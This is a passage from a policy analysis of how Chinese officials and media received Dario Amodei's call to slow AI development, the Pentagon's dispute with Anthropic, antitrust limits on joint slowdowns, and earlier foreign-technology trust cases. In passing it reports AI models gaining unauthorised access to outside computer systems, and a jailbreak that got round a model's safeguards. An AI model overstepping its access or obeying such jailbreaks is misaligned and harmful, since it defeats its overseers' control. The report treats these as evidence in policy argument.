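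The Global Times tried to support this suspicion with evidence of the companies' actions. Its 18 September investigation listed Anthropic's recent deals for computing power: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. It also reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and that Amodei's essay came out the day after news of the plan. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra.

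The newspaper was right to look at conduct, which is harder to fake than an essay, but this evidence proves less than it claimed. Anthropic needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train new models, so it would still have signed some of these deals if it sincerely planned to slow down. The deals do show that Anthropic will keep the means to race if it changes its mind. The share sale is also ambiguous, because a reputation for responsibility may attract some investors, but a chief executive who says that his industry's products could soon take over the internet may frighten others away.

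The Global Times's description of the companies' conduct also omitted the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in August. The newspaper cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, although Anthropic had already disclosed its partial pause. A fair account would have mentioned the pauses, if only to note that they were short and partial.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that "no company will actually slow down". In his view, each American company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going, as in a prisoners' dilemma. Within a week OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Ma was wrong if he meant that no company would ever stop. But OpenAI was responding to its own security failure, not to Amodei's proposal, and its competitors carried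 on.

Qi's article also argues more broadly that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to shared the goal of containing China. The experts' best support for this is that both sides said they wanted to stay ahead of China, the issue that matters most to Beijing. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because America would lose its edge, and Amodei wanted a slowdown that kept the edge. Without those statements, the argument would seem impossible to disprove, since it would treat both a call to slow down and a refusal as reasons for more suspicion. If a call to slow down makes an official more suspicious, a refusal should make him less so.

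Some Americans shared the Chinese critics' doubts about Amodei's motives, so those doubts didn't require any particular hostility to the United States. The People's Daily article quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. The Global Times quotes David Sacks, a former White House official, who called the proposal regulatory capture (an industry's use of regulation to protect itself). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more generous, believing that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thought that every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

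The doubts predated the call to slow down. In May, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published Tang and Hu's (2026) *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*. Responding to Anthropic's paper on competition with China, they attacked the company and concluded that its "well-crafted statements" were really about protecting its business. A reading from Fudan University of Amodei's June essay was calmer, but it too described a coalition of American allies and tighter chip controls as central to his international proposals, and it included advice to keep Anthropic's own position in mind. By September many Chinese readers would have known Anthropic mainly as a company that wanted their country to have fewer chips.

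Some Chinese commentators have seen Anthropic differently. In February 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted it to remove Claude's safety guardrails for unrestricted military use. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation on the same day the Defense Secretary summoned it. One commenter quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* nonetheless described Anthropic's people as idealists, bound to be "crushed under the wheels of power". Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that the dispute led Chinese analysts to ask how far anyone could trust AI from a country whose government might have the legal authority to compel access to it, a concern Americans have long raised about Chinese technology. On this view, even a sincere promise from Amodei might offer little assurance.

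The Global Times printed little of this variety. Its five articles on the call to slow down quoted 11 Chinese experts by name, all of them critical. The quotations show which opinions the newspaper chose to publish, not how common those opinions are among Chinese experts, let alone among officials advising Xi in private. All five articles were in English, for a foreign audience.

### Terms that would leave China further behind

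Other objections did not depend on Amodei's motives. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that the essay was contradictory. Amodei admitted that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, yet he proposed restricting China's access to chips, computing power and models to widen America's lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, said Beijing would naturally ask, if the United States wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

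Some simple arithmetic shows how much Amodei was asking of China. Measure the American lead in months of progress at the old American speed, and suppose that it is six months today and that the United States then drops to half its former speed. For the lead to grow to 12 months over the next three years, China would have to drop to a third of that old speed. The United States would slow by half and China by two-thirds, and China would finish twice as far behind. (The numbers are only an illustration, since Amodei named no speeds.)

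On these terms, proving his sincerity wouldn't help Amodei much, because an official who believed everything he said would also believe that he meant to widen the lead. A company can make its promise of restraint more believable without making the rest of its plan more attractive.

Amodei's two aims are less contradictory than Xiang suggested, however. By the earlier formula, a lead of $L$ months lasts $L/(1-s)$ months if the leader slows to a fraction $s$ of its former speed and the follower doesn't slow at all. At full speed the leader would have made the same progress in only $sL/(1-s)$ months, so the extra time it gains is

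$$\frac{L}{1-s}-\frac{sL}{1-s}=L.$$

However sharply the leader slows down, it gains exactly as many months as it was ahead. With a six-month lead, American companies could spend six extra months on safety before China caught up. Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which he could get either from a lead of 12 to 24 months, the lead Anthropic had recommended in May, or from a slowdown that China joined.

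Amodei's essay includes both a longer American lead and a joint slowdown with China, but every measure that lengthens the lead gives China another reason to stay out of the slowdown. He may have judged that Beijing was unlikely to cooperate anyway, or that a larger lead would give Washington more to bargain with. The first public responses were not encouraging. Xin Qiang, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told Chen Qingrui that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in an existing technological advantage.

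Amodei may also have asked for more than he needed. The formula assumes that China would maintain its speed if America slowed down, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if its laboratories couldn't follow American ones so closely. Chinese laboratories learn from American models by distillation, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from theft. They would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

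If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without new measures against China, the part of the plan that Beijing found most offensive. This depends on China remaining short of chips, and therefore on existing controls. ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be about twice as far behind without distillation and the other ways of following, which may explain why Chinese officials care so much about distillation.

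Delaying model releases wouldn't necessarily look friendly to Beijing either. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait that much longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. A company that held back a model purely for safety would still slow China down, and Chinese officials couldn't easily tell whether it had meant to.

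Finally, Amodei's condition ties the slowdown to the American lead, so a smaller lead allows less of a slowdown. Qi, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7%. A small gap in test scores can still take months to close, so the figure doesn't conflict with ChinaTalk's estimate. But an official who took the 2.7% at face value would conclude that America had almost no lead and could therefore hardly slow down at all.

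### How much of the danger Beijing accepted

Chinese critics said much less against the claim that AI is becoming dangerous. Liu Shaoshan came close to denying it in his remark about exaggeration, but he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously. Li Yong, a trade researcher, described talk of runaway AI as a cover story for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming edge. He was explaining why the companies raised the danger, which is a separate question from whether it exists.

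The Global Times treated the danger as real when that suited its argument. Chen Qingrui cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in four incidents, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. The article used these to argue that the United States should cooperate, because winning a race would not protect anyone from AI. The newspaper thus accepted the companies' reports of accidents as good evidence while rejecting their proposals as self-serving. These positions are consistent, since a company has little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure.

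The best evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously is an updated AI safety governance framework, which China published on 14 September, the same day as Guo's reply. According to The Straits Times, an official standards body drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework says AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", which Amodei had given as his first reason for slowing down. It also warns that the technology's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control".

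An official framework takes much longer than two days to write, so the idea can't have come from Amodei's essay. It may have come from earlier American publications, Chinese laboratories or both. Either way, part of the Chinese state had adopted one of Amodei's main premises without relying on his word. This fits the earlier point that a rival can check a warning more easily than a pledge.

Amodei and the Chinese drafters only partly agreed. Amodei thought that recursive self-improvement had already begun across the industry and needed a response within months. The Chinese drafters described it as a tendency and a possibility, and the passages that The Straits Times quoted call for vigilance, not slower development. A government that shared the worry might only monitor its own companies more closely, or even hurry to catch up before the process took off.

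Some Chinese officials had independently reached a milder version of the warning. State newspapers rejected Amodei's terms and distrusted his reasons, but no official publicly said whether China would slow down if the terms were fair. Reports of a flat Chinese rejection are therefore too simple.

### Restraint and containment in one essay

The episode is a flawed test of whether Beijing believes promises of restraint. Amodei proposed restraint and containment together, so we can't tell from the Chinese response alone which one prompted it. Comparing that response with Chinese responses to two earlier American documents helps somewhat.

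| Date in 2026 | What the Americans wanted | How China responded in public |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Anthropic: tighter chip controls, to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | Science and Technology Daily accuses Anthropic of protecting its business |
| 8 September | Three US agencies: defences against Chinese distillation | The Commerce Ministry condemns American hegemony, threatens countermeasures and offers talks |
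| 12 September | Amodei: slower American progress, together with curbs on China | State newspapers accuse him of self-interest and containment; the Foreign Ministry calls for cooperation |

The three responses are very similar. Amodei repeated requests that Beijing had heard before and added an offer to slow American progress, but the Chinese accusations hardly changed. The curbs on China may have overshadowed the offer, in which case another company could get a better hearing by leaving them out. Or Chinese state media may have been ready to dismiss anything from Anthropic, in which case the offer might have to come from a company with a different record, or from a government.

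The summit makes the responses harder to interpret. Ten days before Xi was due in Washington, Chinese officials had good reason to complain about chip controls and little reason to say they would welcome slower AI progress. Admitting that they wanted it would have let Trump demand something in return. Guo would probably have chosen similar words whether his superiors privately thought the proposal was a trick, a sincere mistake or a promising start. Evidence from later meetings, where the two sides could discuss terms in private, would be more informative than editorials.

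A cleaner test would be an American company holding back without calling for measures against China. Pachocki's statement came close, and OpenAI's two-week training pause in August came closer because it was an action, although it followed an accident. Both came before Amodei's essay. When the Global Times covered the safety of American AI in mid-September, it reported the accidents and warnings in some detail but left out the pause.

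## Could the US government make a company break its promise?

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led Chinese analysts to ask whether the US government could compel access to an American company's AI. A pledge not to race raises the related question of whether the government could force a company that had slowed down to speed up again.

There is no public evidence that the US government can order a company to train a more capable model. But officials can require a company to fill government orders before other customers' orders, exclude it from military work, and perhaps give its computing power to a competitor. They can also withhold the legal protection that companies would need to slow down together. A company might therefore keep its promise and suffer heavy losses, yet barely slow the country's AI development.

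### What officials can compel

The government's most powerful instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, described what its first part, Title I, allows:

- Priority. A company has to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly.
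- Compelled contracts. The president can require a company to accept and carry out a contract.
- Allocation. The president can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but have rarely used the power since.

Priority would only get the government an existing model sooner. To get a better one, it would have to order a model that doesn't exist yet. Federal regulations let companies reject orders for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can force companies to supply products they don't ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly.

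The closest question lawyers have examined is whether the government could make Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks like a new product, which weakens the government's case. The government's best argument is that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. That definition might also cover training a more capable model, and a frontier company would struggle to claim that it doesn't train new models. Anthropic would struggle more than most, because it has already supplied custom models to national security customers. It could object that an order to remove safeguards violates the First Amendment by forcing it to express values it rejects, but that objection seems weaker against an order only to make a model more capable. No court has ruled on either kind of order. The government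 has never used the act to compel a company to make a product the company considers unsafe, according to an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

The government could do more to defeat a pledge by reallocating a company's computing capacity than by ordering the company to train. If "facilities" includes data centres, officials might assign the capacity that a paused company isn't using to a competitor that is still training. American progress would then continue even though the company had kept its word. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a president must find before using Title I that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian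 market. Advanced AI chips might qualify.

Most of the act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the stopgap funding bill, shows that Congress extended them until the stopgap ends, on 11 December at the latest. A separate bill, which a House committee approved 41–0, would renew them until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could still meet that condition by declaring a national emergency himself.

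Export rules restrict who may receive American technology, so they can stop a sale but can't make a company build anything. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies can train models in data centres abroad. Export rules could still interfere with a pledge, because a company that wanted to show Chinese inspectors it had stopped training might need a licence to share the technical details.

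The government has leverage as a customer. It can refuse to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes and offer the contract to a competitor. It can go further and designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars the company's products from government systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Before 2026, the government had reserved that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

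### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Anthropic's contract forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department originally accepted both limits.

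In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused on 26 February and called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

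Rozenshtein had argued that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat failed to do so, and the administration then punished the company instead of commandeering its product. Between 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of a later court opinion.

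The legal effect was narrower than the announcement suggested. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation applied only to customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal briefing, reports that government lawyers later conceded much of this about one of the two designations. Contractors could use Claude for other work, and even as a tool for writing software for a national security system. But contractors that heard the first announcement had good reason to drop Claude before the government's lawyers made that concession.

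According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has assessed. The company survived comfortably, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record. A smaller company with fewer civilian customers might have had to give in.

Anthropic's refusal had less effect on the military. By 25 February other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That doesn't mean the Pentagon broke either of Anthropic's restrictions, since most military uses of Claude were never in dispute.

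### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Designation under section 3252, on defence procurement | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
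| Position in late November 2026 | Anthropic's victory stands | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising officials, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. She called the government's evidence "slim".

The judges in Washington were more deferential to the government from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing military AI during a war.

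The judges' September ruling depended on Anthropic's control over its own model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Nearly every AI developer fits that description, though the majority also relied on Anthropic's stated restrictions and on past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks.

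Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said the company's restrictions covered battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits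 Anthropic describes.

### Would Washington punish a pause?

A company that paused training would give the Pentagon weaker grounds for a designation than Anthropic did. It could keep supplying its existing models unchanged, so officials would have less reason to call it unreliable. They might still argue that the military needs updates, and that a supplier withholding better models is a risk while China improves its own. Anthropic warned in its petition that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

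In that ruling, the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the question was what the company does, "not why", so good intentions would be no defence. The San Francisco ruling, by contrast, protects a company's right to criticise the government. Together the two rulings suggest that an American company may face less risk for making an anti-racing pledge than for keeping it.

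Even making the pledge has some risk. A Trump-aligned think tank urged the appeals court to reject Anthropic's petition and cited the company's own statements about the threat from frontier AI, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. If Anthropic keeps issuing such warnings, they could become slightly more credible abroad, because its opponents have already used them against it in court.

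The US government doesn't appear to have tried to stop the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but those pauses were short and partial. A pause long enough for China to catch up would test the government's patience much more.

For Beijing, the dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will keep some commitments against its government's wishes. Earlier research found that Chinese military researchers treated an American company's abilities as an extension of state power, and this case is hard to reconcile with that view. The dispute is weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep a pledge against racing, because the company was defending limits on how the military uses a model, and one of those limits protects only Americans from surveillance. Amodei also began his statement refusing Hegseth's terms by expressing his belief in using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries".

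The earlier worked example gave a sincere company a 50% chance that its government would let it keep its promise. The dispute suggests splitting this figure in two. Let $q$ be the chance that Washington tries to stop the company from slowing down, and $r$ the chance that the company holds out if it does. The chance that the promise survives is then

$$(1-q)+qr.$$

Suppose that Washington would very probably object to a serious slowdown, so that $q=0.9$. If the official had thought a company had a 40% chance of holding out, the promise would survive 46% of the time, close to the original figure. If Anthropic's refusal persuades him that the chance of holding out is really 80%, the promise survives 82% of the time. After an ordinary pledge, the chance that it slows the whole country rises from about 4% to about 6%:

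$$0.33\times0.6\times0.82\times0.4\approx0.06.$$

But the official would also have noticed how quickly Anthropic's competitors accepted the terms it refused. If he halves the chance that no competitor fills the gap, from 0.4 to 0.2 (again, illustrative numbers), the result falls to about 3%. On these assumptions, Anthropic's stand doesn't make American restraint more likely, because the other companies didn't join it.

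### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

An agreement among competitors would solve that problem, but it could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can slow down by itself without breaking antitrust rules, but if several companies agree on how fast each will improve its products, a court could treat the agreement like a cartel's limit on output, which is almost automatically illegal.

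A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the law doesn't allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar claim.

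The companies' antitrust risk would depend on what they agreed to do. Sharing methods for detecting misbehaving agents is fairly safe, as is publishing a common safety test that each company can choose whether to use. A joint promise not to train a model above a certain size before a certain date is much riskier. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause could also be risky, because one competitor agreeing to leave the market to another is close to a textbook violation unless it is part of a merger or joint venture that regulators accept.

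A friendly administration could promise not to prosecute, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue the companies. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Complete protection would need an act of Congress or some existing exemption.

One such exemption is in the DPA, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when national defence is at risk, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. A president who thought uncontrolled AI agents threatened national defence might use it to let companies coordinate a slowdown.

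Antitrust law therefore gives officials considerable influence over how fast companies develop AI, even if they never order anyone to race. If officials withhold antitrust protection, each company has to decide alone whether to hold back. Amodei recognised this when he asked for government support for the legally difficult parts of his plan. To a foreign government, his request is also an admission that the companies can't slow down together without government help.

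### The lead as common ground in Washington

Few politicians in Washington have shown much interest in giving that protection. In September 2026, Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a slowdown because they wanted America to stay ahead. The White House had already called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and one of the plan's aims was to spread American AI technology abroad.

Trump's opponents often use the same argument. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Hegseth's threat partly because misusing the DPA would end up "weakening our hand in competition with China", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials backed Anthropic in October, saying its position strengthened America's global edge in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security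 Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's supporters and its opponents in the government both argued that their positions would help America keep its lead in AI. They may have chosen this argument mainly because it persuades American judges and voters. Even so, a Chinese official would have little reason to expect a new president to make Washington more tolerant of a slowdown that helped China.

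### The companies' own case for a lead

The companies have encouraged this view. In its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and recommended lighter regulation and export policies that would spread American AI. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operated. Amodei has estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

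Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers was a costly signal. It may have had several motives, including security and a wish to please Washington, but few companies give up that much revenue for a policy they don't support. A company's restraint is believable when it costs the company money, and for the same reason Beijing should take seriously Anthropic's wish to keep Chinese AI behind.

Anthropic argues that a lead for democracies makes restraint safer. It expects that in a close race, American and Chinese companies would release models sooner and without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. If the United States were 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, China would not match that year's major American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to set rules.

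It also doubts that Chinese laboratories would be as careful if they led. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a good reason to worry about misuse, especially of models that anyone can download and modify, but it is weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would slow down under a joint agreement. A company can have poor safeguards because it lacks the staff or computing power to build better ones.

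A longer lead may also be politically necessary for a pause. An administration determined to win would be much more likely to tolerate one if China were two years behind than two months behind. Anthropic may think it has to support the US lead to have any chance of getting Washington's permission to slow down.

One weakness in the argument is that American companies also race each other. Anthropic now bases its willingness to pause partly on its lead over competitors, and a two-year American lead over China would not put it ahead of OpenAI.

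In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing. Under the earlier formula, a leader gains time for safety by slowing down and letting the follower come closer. If the lead keeps growing, either the Americans aren't slowing down or export controls are slowing China even more, and neither would reassure Beijing.

Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage, and that this advantage would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. To China, as the weaker side, talks on those terms could look like an invitation to accept America's rules.

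The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows that even restraint can look threatening from China. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so they could find and fix security flaws. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst whom Anthropic quotes wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

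## Have governments believed promises from foreign technology companies before?

Since 2010, several technology companies have tried to convince a foreign government that their home government would not use them against it, and some spent a great deal of money doing so. In the four best-known cases, the foreign government worried less about the company's sincerity than about what the company's home government could make it do.

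| Company and listener | Promise | Cost to the company | Open to inspection | Law at home | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Britain | No spying or secret access through its equipment | Almost nothing for the 2019 offer; Huawei also paid for an inspection centre | Source code and equipment, by British staff with security clearance | China's National Intelligence Law | A limited role in January 2020, then a ban in July |
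| Kaspersky, United States | Data processing in Switzerland and outside review | New data facilities and review centres | Source code and updates, at the company's centres | Russian laws on helping the security service | A ban in 2024 |
| TikTok, United States | American control over American users' data | More than $2 billion, by its own account | Source code, by Oracle | Chinese intelligence law | A 2024 law requiring a sale |
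| Microsoft, European governments | European data stays in Europe; Microsoft fights foreign orders in court | European facilities and legal costs | Some source code, by France's cybersecurity agency | The CLOUD Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Most keep buying; France restricts the most sensitive state data |

### Huawei's inspection centre

In 2019 Washington was urging its allies to keep Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, out of their new 5G mobile networks. On 14 May Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, told reporters in London that the company would sign "no-spy agreements" with governments, including Britain's (Sandle, 2019, *Huawei willing to sign no-spy pacts with governments*). Huawei was prepared to write the promise into government contracts (Churchill and Gan, *Huawei will commit to ‘no-spy agreements’ to win government contracts*), but a State Department official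 confirmed that Washington still considered the company a security risk. The next day President Trump signed an executive order that let the Commerce Department ban technology from foreign adversaries. The department also announced that it was adding Huawei to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American companies can't export without a licence.

Britain could learn almost nothing about Huawei's intentions from its offer, because a company that intended to spy would have signed too. Under a contract, Britain could have sued only after discovering the spying. Richard (2025) told the French Senate in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* that China's National Intelligence Law also requires companies to support and assist the intelligence services at home and abroad. Huawei denied that the law could make it spy for Beijing, but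 British ministers had no way to test that.

Britain could inspect Huawei's technology rather than rely only on the company's promises. Since 2010 Huawei had paid for an inspection centre in Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance examined its source code and equipment. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board, chaired by a senior British intelligence official, reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. The inspectors had found serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, which British officials did not blame on the Chinese state. They also couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

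After more than eight years of inspection, British officials knew a lot about the quality of Huawei's engineering but very little about what Huawei would do if Beijing gave it an order. They still found the centre useful. In January 2020 the government let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network.

Six months later it reversed the decision, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and telling operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The official reason was that new American export rules would force Huawei to replace many of its chips, and British experts couldn't vouch for the replacements. Pressure from Washington and from the governing party's members of parliament probably mattered too. As far as anyone has shown, Huawei had not broken its promise in the meantime.

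### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, took a more expensive approach. After the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software in 2017, it began moving the storage and processing of many foreign customers' data to Switzerland. It also opened "transparency centres" where governments and business customers could review its source code and updates.

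The Commerce Department used the powers in Trump's executive order to review Kaspersky's American sales. During the review, which lasted almost three years, Kaspersky met officials several times and proposed ways to reduce the risk. In June 2024 the department banned the sales anyway, its first such action, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*.

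In its published reasoning, the *Final Determination* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions the Swiss servers once, listing them among the foreign interests that brought Kaspersky's sales within the department's powers. The bureau's case rested on Russia's jurisdiction over Kaspersky. The company did much of its development in Russia, its founder and majority owner lived there, and Russian law obliged it to help the Federal Security Service (FSB). Kaspersky didn't dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests. The bureau therefore had to show only that Russia could use the software to harm American customers, not that Kaspersky had ever harmed one.

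Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing, but employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems that served American customers. When it cited its rules on handling data, the officials answered that its leaders could change them "at will". It also described safeguards against putting malicious code on customers' computers. The officials replied that, without planting any code, Kaspersky could tell Russian hackers which computers ran vulnerable software or leave chosen customers exposed by withholding updates.

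Inspection can't do much about this last danger, because a reviewer may find a back door in today's source code but can't tell whether the company will withhold an update next year. An American appeals court reasoned similarly about Anthropic in 2026, when it relied on the company's ability to alter Claude in the future.

The officials also noted that none of Kaspersky's technical proposals was "completely effective", a standard that hardly any company could meet. If Beijing judged American AI companies by that standard, it could dismiss almost any safeguard they offered. Every frontier company answers to a home government, and its leaders can rewrite its internal policies, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

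### TikTok's Project Texas

TikTok appears to have spent more on reassurance than either Huawei or Kaspersky. Its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, and Americans feared that Beijing could obtain users' data or manipulate what they saw. Under a plan called Project Texas, TikTok moved American users' data to servers run by Oracle, an American company, and created a separate subsidiary to control access to it. In a draft agreement with the US government, TikTok also offered to let Oracle review its source code and to let officials shut the app down in America if TikTok broke certain terms.

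The shutdown clause would have given TikTok a strong reason to keep its promises, because a breach could have shut it out of the whole American market. But officials would first have had to detect the breach. The government said that the source code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle would have needed about three years to review it. TikTok would have kept changing the code during the review.

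ByteDance had also damaged its own case in December 2022, when it admitted that employees had obtained data on American journalists while trying to trace leaks. Nobody showed that the Chinese government had ordered this, but the incident proved that staff could misuse the data, and it happened while TikTok was asking the US government to trust its controls.

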